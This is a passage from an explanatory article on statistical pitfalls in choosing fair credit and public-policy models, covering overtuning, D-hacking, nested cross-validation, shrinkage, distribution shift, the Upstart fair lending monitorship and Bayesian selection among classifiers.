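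Schneider and colleagues reanalysed tuning runs from seven published collections. They left out runs in which tuning had improved true performance by less than 0.001, because the ratio is unstable when the improvement is that small. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and about 10% had relative overtuning above 1. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two had some in more than half of their runs.

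They then examined 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, on datasets of 500 to 5,000 records. The odds of overtuning were about half as high with 5,000 records as with 500. Longer searches raised the odds, though the effect levelled off.

The odds of overtuning depended heavily on the model family. Compared with a penalised linear model, they were five times as high for CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, nearly four times as high for XGBoost, and a little over three times as high for a neural network. Other collections gave a different ranking, with boosted trees fairly robust and neural networks more prone to overtuning. A developer can therefore expect families to overtune at different rates, but can't assume which will be worst.

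The study covered only predictive measures, so it didn't test disparity, which is probably more vulnerable to overfitting. In most of the collections, searches that optimised log loss, which uses every person's exact score, overfit less than searches that optimised accuracy, which only counts people on the right side of a threshold. A true-positive-rate gap, like accuracy, depends on a threshold, and most of its error comes from the smaller group.

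Fairness also makes meta-overfitting more serious. Schneider and colleagues treat the absolute validation error as unimportant because a search needs only the ranking. That's reasonable for accuracy, but a lender may have to tell a regulator how large its disparity is, or show that it is below a limit. A 2-point error in that figure matters even if the lender has chosen the right model.

### D-hacking

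A lender can also produce a misleading figure on purpose. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) uses the term "discrimination hacking", or D-hacking, for a search that produces a model which looks fair only on the data used to judge it. The name refers to p-hacking, in which researchers repeat an analysis in different ways until a result is statistically significant. A well-meaning developer who tries many models and reports the best result does the same thing.

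Their demonstration used four model families, each trained with Fairlearn to reduce the selection-rate gap between men and women. They repeated the training on ten random splits of Boston mortgage data and of the German Credit data. The table gives, in percentage points, the average gap over all ten splits, then the gap on the split where logistic regression did best.

| Family | Mortgages: average | Mortgages: selected split | German Credit: average | German Credit: selected split |
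|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

On the mortgage data, logistic regression had about twice the average gap of any other family, yet it ranked first on the selected split. A lender that preferred logistic regression for other reasons could publish the result from that split as evidence that it had compared four families and chosen the fairest.

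Black and colleagues picked the split because it favoured logistic regression, so the table shows that such a result is possible, but not how often it happens. The German Credit figures are weaker evidence because the families' average gaps are within about 1 point of each other. Logistic regression may not be the least fair family there, so its win on one split may not be misleading.

Someone can make a model look fairer by choosing a favorable data split, and Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) warn that they can also hack a fairness metric by changing how they evaluate a single finished model. *Fairness hacking* (2024) uses the term in its title for similar practices that conceal unfairness.

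US courts guard against chance findings mainly when those findings favour the plaintiff, who has often had to show that a disparity is statistically significant. Black and colleagues argue that a firm claiming its model is fair should face comparable scrutiny. At a minimum, they want firms to cross-validate fairness results and report confidence intervals, as they would for accuracy. They also propose that firms record every analysis and register their testing plan in advance.

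Keeping such a record takes little effort and would expose the choice of split in the table. Registration is easier to evade, since a lender that already holds the data can try several tests privately and then register the one that worked. Registration would be more convincing if the test data did not exist yet, or if someone else held them.

### Keeping a test set untouched

The simplest statistical defence is to use a test set that played no part in the search. In the original example, the average gap measured on such a set would be 4.2 points instead of 2.6.

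This uses up data. If the test set also has 200 repayers from group B, the standard error is still about 2.9 points. A 95% interval around 4.2 would run from about −1.5 to 9.9, which includes the 8-point gap of a typical candidate. The lender can learn more by testing its current model on the same people. Suppose that model has a gap of 8 points, and its errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the new model's. The difference between the two gaps has a standard error of only 1.8 points, so the interval for an improvement of 3.8 points runs from 0.2 to 7.4. The lender can be fairly confident that the new model has a smaller gap, but it can't be confident about how much smaller.

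Accuracy needs the same check, because a candidate may have reached the accuracy floor by luck, just as it may have won on disparity. This is probably partly why, in the audits by Gillis and colleagues, alternatives that met the limit on false positives during the search often exceeded it on test data.

A test set can serve as a final check only once. If the selected model does poorly on it and the lender goes on to test the runner-up and then the next candidate, the lender is using the test set as a second validation set. Before testing, the lender should decide what result would count as failure and what it would do in that case, such as keep its current model.

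Reserving a third set of data to choose among the best configurations may do more harm than good. Schneider and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Lévesque that tuned support vector machines on 118 datasets. Holding out extra data to select the final configuration made the result worse because it left less data for the search.

### Cross-validation and nested cross-validation

Cross-validation reduces noise during the search. In the five-fold version, the developer divides the data into five parts and trains each configuration five times, leaving out a different part each time, so every person is used for validation once. If the lender has 1,000 repayers from group B, a single 20% validation set contains 200 of them, while cross-validation uses all 1,000. The standard error of the gap falls from 2.9 points to about 1.3, and the share of the measured advantage that persists rises from 70%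 to about 92%. The calculation treats the five models from one configuration as interchangeable, so model families whose results vary a lot with retraining will gain less.

The reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues supports this. Compared with a single validation set, five-fold cross-validation reduced the odds of overtuning by about 25%, and repeating it five times with new splits reduced them by 38%. The two methods take 5 and 25 times as many training runs, respectively, as a single validation set.

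The winner's cross-validated gap is still too low on average, because the lender chose it for being low. Nested cross-validation corrects this by repeating the whole search:

1. Divide the data into five outer parts and set one aside.
2. Run the full search on the other four, with cross-validation inside them. This includes choosing the family, the hyperparameters and the decision threshold.
3. Retrain the winner on those four parts and measure it on the part set aside.
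4. Repeat for each outer part and average the results.

With 50 configurations and five inner folds, this takes 1,250 training runs, plus five to retrain the winners. The lender then needs another 250 runs to choose the model it will use. The selection effect is largest on small datasets, but these are also cheap to train on. Hays and colleagues put their computing cost at about $0.00004 per model for samples of 3,000 records, so 1,500 runs would cost about six cents.

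The main drawback of nested cross-validation is that it evaluates the search, not the final model. The five outer searches may even select different model families. If three select forests and two select boosted trees, the average score mixes results from both, though the lender does learn that its data don't clearly favour either family.

### Correcting the measured gap

A lender that can't spare data for a test set can instead correct the validation figure, for example by widening its confidence interval. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, which assumes that the lender measured one model. If the lender measured 50, the Bonferroni correction allows each interval an error rate of 0.05/50, or 0.1%, so that all 50 hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. Each interval must then extend 3.29 standard errors on each side. The correction remains valid however the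 lender picks the winner.

In the original example, the winner's interval then runs from −7.0 to 12.2 points, which is too wide to be useful. The comparison with the current model is better but still inconclusive. The measured improvement averages 5.4 points, with a margin of 6.1, so the lender can't rule out no improvement. With a fresh test set of the same size, the lender could only just rule it out.

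The Bonferroni correction makes intervals wider than necessary when candidates' errors are highly correlated. Hays and colleagues cite newer methods for inference about the winner of a comparison. An interval can be narrower if the winner is far ahead of the other candidates, since luck is then less likely to have decided the result.

Shrinkage corrects the estimate itself by pulling each measured gap towards the average of the pool. In the example, the winner is 5.4 points below the average of 8 and 70% of that should persist, so its corrected gap is

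8 − 0.70 × 5.4 ≈ 4.2 points

The lender can estimate the 70% from its own results. The measured gaps have a variance of 5.7 squared points. The lender can estimate how much of that variance is error by resampling the people in the validation set many times and measuring every candidate on each resample. Here the estimate is 1.7, which leaves 4.0 as real variation between models, or 70% of the total (4.0/5.7).

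If the same share of every candidate's advantage should persist, shrinkage changes the estimates but not the ranking. When the share differs between families, shrinkage can change the winner. Suppose two families both have an average gap of 8 points. A candidate from the first measures 5, and 90% of its advantage should persist. A candidate from the second measures 4, but only 40% of its advantage should persist. Their corrected gaps are 5.3 and 6.4, so the lender should choose the first candidate, although the second looked fairer.

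Shrinkage needs no extra data and little computation, but it relies on assumptions. An exceptional model would look like a lucky one, so shrinkage would overestimate its gap. Shrinkage also can't remove the error that all the candidates share, which has a standard deviation of 2.6 points in the example. The corrected gap is therefore more reliable for comparing models than for reporting how large the disparity is.

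Bayesian optimisation can do something similar during the search, because its statistical model smooths out some of the noise. According to Schneider and colleagues, Lévesque found that choosing the configuration with the best predicted score, instead of the best measured score, could improve performance on new data.

### Using the same test data more than once

A reusable holdout lets a developer check many models against one test set without gradually fitting the models to it. Software keeps the test data hidden and limits what the developer learns from each check. In a common version, the developer submits a gap measured on other data. If the gap on the hidden data is about the same, the software returns the developer's figure. Otherwise, it returns the gap on the hidden data with random noise added, and the developer uses up part of a fixed allowance.

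The method's main drawback is the noise it adds. With 200 repayers in group B, the hidden gap already has a standard error of 2.9 points, and the added noise may make the answer too imprecise to separate good candidates from bad ones. The method suits a bank with hundreds of thousands of records better than a small lender.

Black and colleagues favour a related approach, discrimination stress testing, in which a regulator would run lenders' models on a hypothetical population that the lenders cannot see. The researchers acknowledge earlier evidence that developers can overfit even a confidential test set, so the regulator would have to replace the data regularly or use several sets.

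There is also evidence that repeated testing can be fairly harmless. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Roelofs and co-authors that found little substantial overfitting in Kaggle competitions, where entrants evaluate many models on the same public test set. But that finding concerns overall performance, and it may not apply to a fairness gap that depends on a few hundred people.

### Testing whether an improvement exists

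Sometimes an analyst needs to know whether a fairer model exists at all, for example when a plaintiff claims that a lender could have used one. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, provide a test of the hypothesis that no model in a chosen class improves on the current one. To count as an improvement, a model must be more accurate for each group and have a smaller disparity. The analyst can also require improvements of a given size, such as a disparity at least 20% lower.

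1. Split the data at random, for example into halves.
2. Search one half for a promising alternative, using almost any search method.
3. On the other half, test separately whether the alternative is more accurate for group A, more accurate for group B and less unfair. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable if there were no real improvement. Keep the largest of the three, since all three conditions must hold.
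4. Repeat with new random splits and take the median of the resulting p-values.
5. Conclude that an improvement exists if the median is below half the usual limit, so 0.025 instead of 0.05.

Suppose seven splits give p-values of 0.004, 0.010, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030, 0.090 and 0.210. The median is 0.020, so the analyst concludes that the current model can be improved. With a single split and a limit of 0.05, the conclusion would have depended on which split was drawn, since two of the seven p-values are above 0.05.

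The stricter limit compensates for the repeated splits. If no improvement exists, each split has at most a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least half of the splits produce one is then at most twice that, or 5%. These guarantees hold approximately in large samples.

Repeated splitting also makes D-hacking harder. An analyst who secretly tried ten single splits and reported the best would have up to a 40% chance of a false alarm if the results were independent. Auerbach and colleagues prove that the median p-value is harder to manipulate if the analyst uses enough splits. Seven are enough when the p-values are independent, but p-values from overlapping data are dependent, and the paper gives no exact number for that case.

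The test needs a lot of data, because it uses half for the search and half for the evaluation. The stricter limit and the three conditions can make real improvements harder to detect. The test also doesn't certify a particular model, since each split may produce a different one. Auerbach and colleagues suggest running the search again on all the data to get a model to use, but this leaves no fresh data to test that model on.

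They applied the method to a hospital's algorithm that selects patients for extra care. Searching only linear models, they found that the hospital could greatly reduce disparity without losing accuracy. They could not establish that it could greatly improve accuracy without increasing disparity.

They analyze manipulation by an analyst who wants to find an improvement. A lender defending its model has the opposite incentive, and could run a weak search over one family, find nothing and present the result as evidence that no fairer model exists. The test doesn't protect against this. It is guaranteed to eventually detect an improvement only if the search method would find one given enough data, so the lender would also have to show that its search was serious.

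## Do the gains hold for later applicants, other places and retrained models?

Even an untouched test set usually comes from the same months, places and lending policy as the training data. But a lender uses its model on people who apply later, perhaps in new regions, and replaces the model from time to time. So it also needs to know whether the chosen model will still have the smaller gap next year, whether it would have a smaller gap in another state, and whether the same family would win a search on newer data. These questions can have different answers. For example, a forest might keep its advantage over the old model for three years, even though a new search after one year would have picked boosted trees.

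### How a ranking of families can reverse

Suppose a lender compares boosted trees with a logistic regression. The trees approve 90% of applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would default, in both group A and group B. The logistic regression approves 80% of repayers in group A and 70% in group B, and half the defaulters in each. At the time of the search, 80% of applicants in group A and 70% in group B would repay. Then a large employer closes, and group B's repayment rate falls to 50%.

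| | Group A approved | Group B approved, before | Group B approved, after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 78% | 72% | 60% | 6 points | 18 points |
| Logistic regression | 74% | 64% | 60% | 10 points | 14 points |

Neither model has changed. The trees are better at telling repayers from defaulters, so their approvals fall further when group B's repayment rate falls. A lender that measured the true-positive-rate gap would see no reversal, because that gap stays at zero for the trees and 10 points for the logistic regression. (In a real recession the error rates would probably move too.)

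A change in group B's share of applicants doesn't affect the gap between the groups if the model, the threshold and the mix of people within each group stay the same. But it does affect overall accuracy, which may decide which family the lender picks. In the earlier example where one family was slightly more accurate overall but much worse for a small group B, that family loses its lead if group B grows from 5% to 6% of applicants. When the lender retrains, group size can affect the gap too, because settings that prevent overfitting can stop a model from learning a small group's pattern.

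The mix of people inside a group can also change. In the mortgage study by Samad and colleagues, naive Bayes had zero gap for people of colour as a whole but a large gap for Black applicants. If Black applicants became a larger part of the pooled group, the pooled gap would probably grow.

Lenders also see repayment only for the people they approve, so their records can favour the model family that most resembles their old model. Suppose 100 people in group B would repay, and the lender's old logistic regression approved 60 of them. A new logistic regression ranks people much as the old one did, so it approves 57 of those 60 but only 5 of the other 40. Boosted trees approve 50 of the 60 and 35 of the 40. In the lender's records, the new logistic regression approves 95% of group B's repayers and the trees approve 83%. Among all 100 repayers, the figures are 62% and 85%. A random test split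 of the records has the same flaw.

*Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), a report by Relman Colfax, the law firm that monitored the online lender, describes this limitation. Upstart's training data contained only loans that it had approved and applicants had accepted. If an earlier model had wrongly refused creditworthy people, that mistake would not show up in the results of either the current model or an alternative. The bank-account data in *Turning the Tables* have less of this problem, because the bank had screened out applicants only through regulatory checks and basic conditions such as age and residence. A lender could get similar evidence by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, though this would cause some extra defaults.

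### Later cohorts in public services

The most direct evidence about time comes from public services. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four problems:

- which former inmates in Johnson County, Kansas, should get mental health outreach
- which apartment buildings San Jose should inspect
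- which students in El Salvador are likely to drop out
- which school projects on the US crowdfunding site DonorsChoose are likely to go unfunded

In each setting, the organisation can help only a fixed number, such as 500 people, so it selects the cases with the highest scores. The researchers measured performance as precision among the selected cases, and disparity as the ratio of two groups' true-positive rates, where 1 means the rates are equal.

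Their procedure follows the way an agency would use a model:

1. Train many configurations from several families, including logistic regression, decision trees, forests and boosting, on one cohort.
2. Use the next cohort to choose a configuration and decide how many places each group should get.
3. Retrain that configuration with the newer data included.
4. Measure its precision and disparity on the cohort after that.

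They repeated this over 5 to 10 cohorts per problem. When they chose models for precision alone, large disparities persisted. In Johnson County, the true-positive rate was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. Reserving places for each group, which amounts to setting separate thresholds, brought the ratio of true-positive rates close to 1 on later cohorts. Average precision changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any of the four problems.

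This is good evidence that a fairness gain can last, but the gain came from the group thresholds. It made no practical difference whether Rodolfa and colleagues chose the model before or after adjusting for disparity. In one Johnson County cohort they examined closely, every unadjusted model had a significant disparity, so choosing a different model family from that pool would not have removed it.

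In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, the same researchers, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), tested fairness-aware selection directly on these four problems. They used two selection rules, each at eight levels of strictness. One took the most precise model within a limit on disparity, and the other took the fairest model within a permitted loss of precision. On the crowdfunding data, selection could remove the disparity, but only by giving up nearly half the precision. In Johnson County, a ratio of 1.27 remained on average even after a large loss of precision. In San Jose, selection didn't reduce the disparity at any level of strictness.

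Lamba and colleagues state that they set the group thresholds on one cohort and tested them on a later one, but are less clear about whether they did the same for model selection. If they chose and scored the models on the same cohort, model selection did badly even with access to outcomes that would not be available in practice.

These results are discouraging for across-family search, though they may not carry over fully to lending. An agency that can help very few people will have low true-positive rates in every group, so the ratio between groups can look large even when the gap is small. Rates of 6% and 4% give a ratio of 1.5 but a gap of only 2 percentage points. Most lenders also can't use separate thresholds for each group, which worked so well here. Lamba and colleagues warn that selection depends heavily on which configurations the developer tries, and partly on luck.

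Very few studies follow a choice among model families into later cohorts. These two papers have the same authors and cover the same four problems. They also track a selection rule that could pick a different family each time, so they don't show whether the fairest family in one cohort tended to be the fairest in the next.

The selection effect also appeared over time when Rodolfa and colleagues chose a separate model for each group. In Johnson County this worked less well for Hispanic people, who were about 11% of each cohort. The researchers' explanation is that a model chosen on so few people tends to look more precise than it is. The procedure therefore overestimates how many Hispanic people in need each place will reach and reserves too few places for them, so their true-positive rate is too low on the next cohort. When the researchers resampled the data so that Hispanic people made up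 more than 20%, separate models did about as well as a single one.

### Bank fraud data that change over time

Fraud patterns also change because fraudsters adapt to the model. *Turning the Tables* provides artificial data for studying this, generated from a bank's real account applications. The data comes in six versions, each with a million applications over eight months. The researchers trained models on the first six months and tested them on the last two.

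In Variant IV, the fraud rate during the first six months is 0.3% in one age group and 1.7% in the other. In the last two months it is 1.5% in both. In Variant V, the fraud rates are equal throughout, but two extra inputs make fraud easier to detect in one group, only until the sixth month.

The researchers trained the same 100 configurations of LightGBM on every version. In Variants IV and V, where the data change over time, the models caught less fraud than in comparable versions without that change, and the drop was much larger in Variant V. The five configurations that caught the most fraud in the basic version were not necessarily the best in the others. Under Variants IV and V, several other configurations combined fairness and performance better.

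A bank that tuned its model on stable data could end up with the wrong configuration. But all 100 configurations belong to one family, so the experiment can't show whether boosted trees would keep the lead they had over four other families in the earlier study by Cruz and colleagues. The shifts, such as a fivefold rise in one group's fraud rate, are also deliberately severe to stress the models and aren't meant as forecasts.

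### Does the same configuration stay fair after retraining?

If a model looked fair by chance, retraining it can remove the apparent gain, even on the same records. Newer records also reflect any real change in the population. Robles Herrera, Monjezi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Fairness of ML Software Configurations*, tested whether hyperparameters affect fairness the same way from year to year.

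Researchers trained many configurations of five model families on US census income data from 2014, 2015 and 2018. The families were decision trees, random forests, logistic regression, support vector machines and discriminant analysis, which models how the inputs vary within each outcome and assigns a new case to the more likely outcome. They measured each configuration's disparity as the average of its true-positive-rate and false-positive-rate gaps. They then fitted a second model to predict disparity from the hyperparameters, using one year's data, and tested it on another year's.

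They scored these predictions with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average disparity)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and an R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than using the later year's average for every configuration. Within a single year, the best method usually scored above 0.8. The table gives its results across years, with two tests in each cell. One of the tests one year apart predicts 2014 from 2015.

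| Family | Sex, 1 year apart | Race, 1 year apart | Sex, 3–4 years apart | Race, 3–4 years apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant analysis | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.37 | 0.99, 0.99 | Both 0 or below |
| Logistic regression | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.62, 0.52 | 0.96, 0.95 | Both 0 or below |
| Support vector machine | 0.54, 0.68 | 0.41, 0 or below | 0 or below, 0.07 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| Random forest | Both 0 or below | 0.39, 0 or below | 0 or below, 0.65 | Both 0 or below |
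| Decision tree | Both 0 or below | Both 0 or below | Both 0 or below | Both 0 or below |

Prediction failed completely in 8 of the 20 tests one year apart and in 12 of the 20 over the longer periods. For sex, but not for race, what a developer learned about logistic regression in 2014 was still useful in 2018.

R² can be low even when the ranking of configurations hasn't changed. Suppose the predicted gaps for three configurations are 4, 5 and 6 points and the actual gaps are 7, 8 and 9. R² is then −12.5, although the order is right and a lender would still pick the best configuration. To show whether the ranking changed, Robles Herrera and colleagues would need to report how well the predicted and actual rankings agree. The forests' poor scores may also partly reflect a lack of variation. In 2014, the typical spread of their disparities by sex was only about 10% of the average, against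 about 70% for logistic regression, so there was little for the second model to predict. That doesn't explain the decision trees' poor scores, because their spread was about as wide as logistic regression's.

The high scores are easier to interpret, because an R² near 1 means both the levels and most of the ranking carried over. A lender could then reasonably reuse its old tuning results, but otherwise it should search again. The study made its predictions separately within each family, so it doesn't test whether the fairest family in 2014 was also the fairest in 2018.

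### Would the choice hold in another place?

A ranking can reverse between places, just as it can over time. In the example with boosted trees and logistic regression, "before" and "after" could be two states with the same number of applicants from each group. The trees have the smaller gap in one state and the logistic regression has the smaller gap in the other. If the lender pools the two states, both families have a gap of exactly 12 points, so a test on the pooled data would give the lender no reason to prefer either family, even though their gaps clearly differ within each state.

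Existing comparisons of families provide little evidence of how often this happens. The two mortgage studies that ranked forests in opposite ways differed in more than place, and neither applied a model trained on one population to the other. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues used census data from eight states, but their averages over all the tasks don't show whether the same family had the smallest gap in each state.

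According to Relman Colfax, Upstart provides a common model to many banks and investors, whose applicants, prices and approval rules differ. The monitor measured disparities among applicants who would have been eligible at one or more of the partner banks. This made sense for judging the model as a whole, but an individual bank's applicants could have a larger or smaller gap than the whole pool.

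A lender can test whether the gains hold in other places with data it already has. It leaves out one state, runs the whole search on the others, and measures the chosen model on the state it left out. Repeating this for every state shows how often the search chooses the same model family and how much of that family's advantage remains in the omitted state. Results will be noisy for states with few applicants from the smaller group.

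### The Upstart monitorship

The Upstart case shows how hard it can be to put a fairer model into use after finding it. In 2020, two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that Upstart's use of education data could disadvantage borrowers of colour. That December, the groups and Upstart appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The monitor's final report is *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024).

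The monitor compared groups by the ratio of their approval rates and treated a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to require a search for alternatives. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in data from early 2021, late 2021 and early 2022. The ratio for Hispanic applicants was less stable. It was favourable in early 2021 but adverse, though not below 0.90, in Upstart's own figures for early 2022.

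The search varied the model's inputs and hyperparameters but didn't compare different model families. It found an alternative that would have reduced the disparity for Black applicants and that the monitor thought would probably have met Upstart's business needs. The monitor found the alternative and Upstart's model essentially indistinguishable in how well they predicted default. But Upstart also predicts early repayment, which affects investors' returns, and its own accuracy measure combined default and early repayment.

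The parties disagreed about how to tell whether the alternative was accurate enough. In an invented example, the existing model scores 80.0 on some accuracy measure, with an uncertainty range of 78.5 to 81.5, and the alternative scores 79.2. The alternative passes the monitor's test because its score falls within the existing model's range. Upstart preferred to estimate the difference between the models directly. Both models make predictions about the same loans, so much of the uncertainty cancels. The difference might then be 0.8, with a range of 0.4 to 1.2, which would make the alternative clearly less accurate by Upstart's test.

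Upstart's calculation is the better way to find out whether the models differ, but it doesn't show whether a difference of 0.8 matters. The monitor argued that a statistically significant difference can be too small to matter in practice, and that some of its tests on other data supported this. The monitor's own rule also has a weakness, because the range of uncertainty is wider when there are fewer data. A lender with a quarter as many records would have a range twice as wide and might have to accept twice the loss.

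A tolerance fixed in advance would avoid both problems. Some lenders already have one, sometimes based on how far they let a model's performance decline before rebuilding it. Upstart replied that this approach might suit other institutions but not a company that depends on outside lenders and investors, who are highly sensitive to accuracy.

The parties never resolved this. Relman Colfax accepted that a court might side with Upstart, but warned that lenders will rarely adopt an alternative if it must match the existing model exactly. The existing model has an advantage in that comparison because its developers optimised it for the measure used.

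Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished the analysis. The monitor therefore recommended repeating the procedure at every update instead of adopting that alternative, so nobody learned whether the alternative would have stayed fairer for later borrowers. Upstart agreed to test before each update and to search whenever a ratio fell below 0.90, but it did not agree to the monitor's standard for accuracy. If a model is out of date before an outside review ends, a lender gains more from a search it can repeat quickly than from one very thorough search.

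### Monitoring the model and choosing again

A lender can measure the selection-rate gap as soon as it makes its decisions, but it has to wait months or years for the repayment records it needs to estimate true-positive rates. It should also track each group's share of applicants and repayment rate, since a change in either can be an early sign that the old ranking no longer holds.

With 1,000 applicants a quarter, as in the earlier example, the gap has a standard error of about 3 points, so it could change by 8 points between two quarters by chance. The lender can detect smaller differences between models by keeping the best ones from the other families and having them score every new application without affecting decisions. Comparing all the models on the same people removes much of the noise. If another family has a smaller gap for several quarters in a row and still meets the accuracy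 floor, the lender has reason to reconsider its choice.

Recent research automates the choice. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, posted in October 2026, choose among classifiers that are already trained, while new cases and their outcomes arrive. They give each classifier a utility:

utility = accuracy − λ × selection-rate gap − cost of using the classifier

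Here λ is the weight that the organisation puts on fairness. The method, called Thompson sampling, works as follows:

1. For each classifier, keep a probability distribution over its accuracy and another over its selection rate in each group.
2. When a case arrives, draw a random value from every distribution and calculate each classifier's utility from the draws.
3. Use the classifier with the highest result for this case.
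4. Update its selection rate immediately, and its accuracy when the true outcome arrives.

A classifier with little history has wide distributions, so the method sometimes draws a high utility for it and tries it again. As evidence accumulates, the method settles on the best classifier.

Kher and colleagues tested the method on four tabular datasets, in simulations of 50,000 cases each. They used the same 18 types of classifier throughout, including logistic regression, boosted trees, models trained with a fairness penalty and some deliberately biased models. On credit-card default data, with all the weight on fairness, the gap of the classifier in use was on average 0.2 points larger than that of the fairest classifier. When the classifiers were used in turn, the difference was 5.0 points. On Adult, where the smaller racial group is about 15% of the data, the differences were 2.4 and 9.3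 points. The method is slower with small groups because it takes longer to learn their selection rates.

The experiments don't test how well the method adapts to change. Every simulated stream came from a fixed dataset, and the theory assumes that the population and the group shares stay constant. If the best classifier changed after 50,000 cases, the accumulated history would delay the switch. A lender could give old cases less weight, but would have to test that itself. Kher and colleagues also found that other methods sometimes did better with 10,000 cases or fewer, or with long delays before outcomes arrived, and many lenders face both conditions.

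Lending adds the problem of missing outcomes. The method assumes that every true label eventually arrives, but a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If the lender updates its accuracy estimates using only approved applicants, a classifier that approves only the safest people will look the most accurate.

A lender may not need Thompson sampling to choose one classifier for each application. Running all 18 small tabular models takes little compute and gives the lender 18 predictions, rather than one, to check against each outcome. It also avoids deciding similar applications with different models while the method is still learning. Thompson sampling makes more sense when each prediction is expensive, as with the human reviewers and large language models in the same study.

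Choosing a new model also brings back the selection effect. If the lender picks a replacement using one quarter's applications, it has to wait for the next quarter's applications to check whether the replacement is really fairer.
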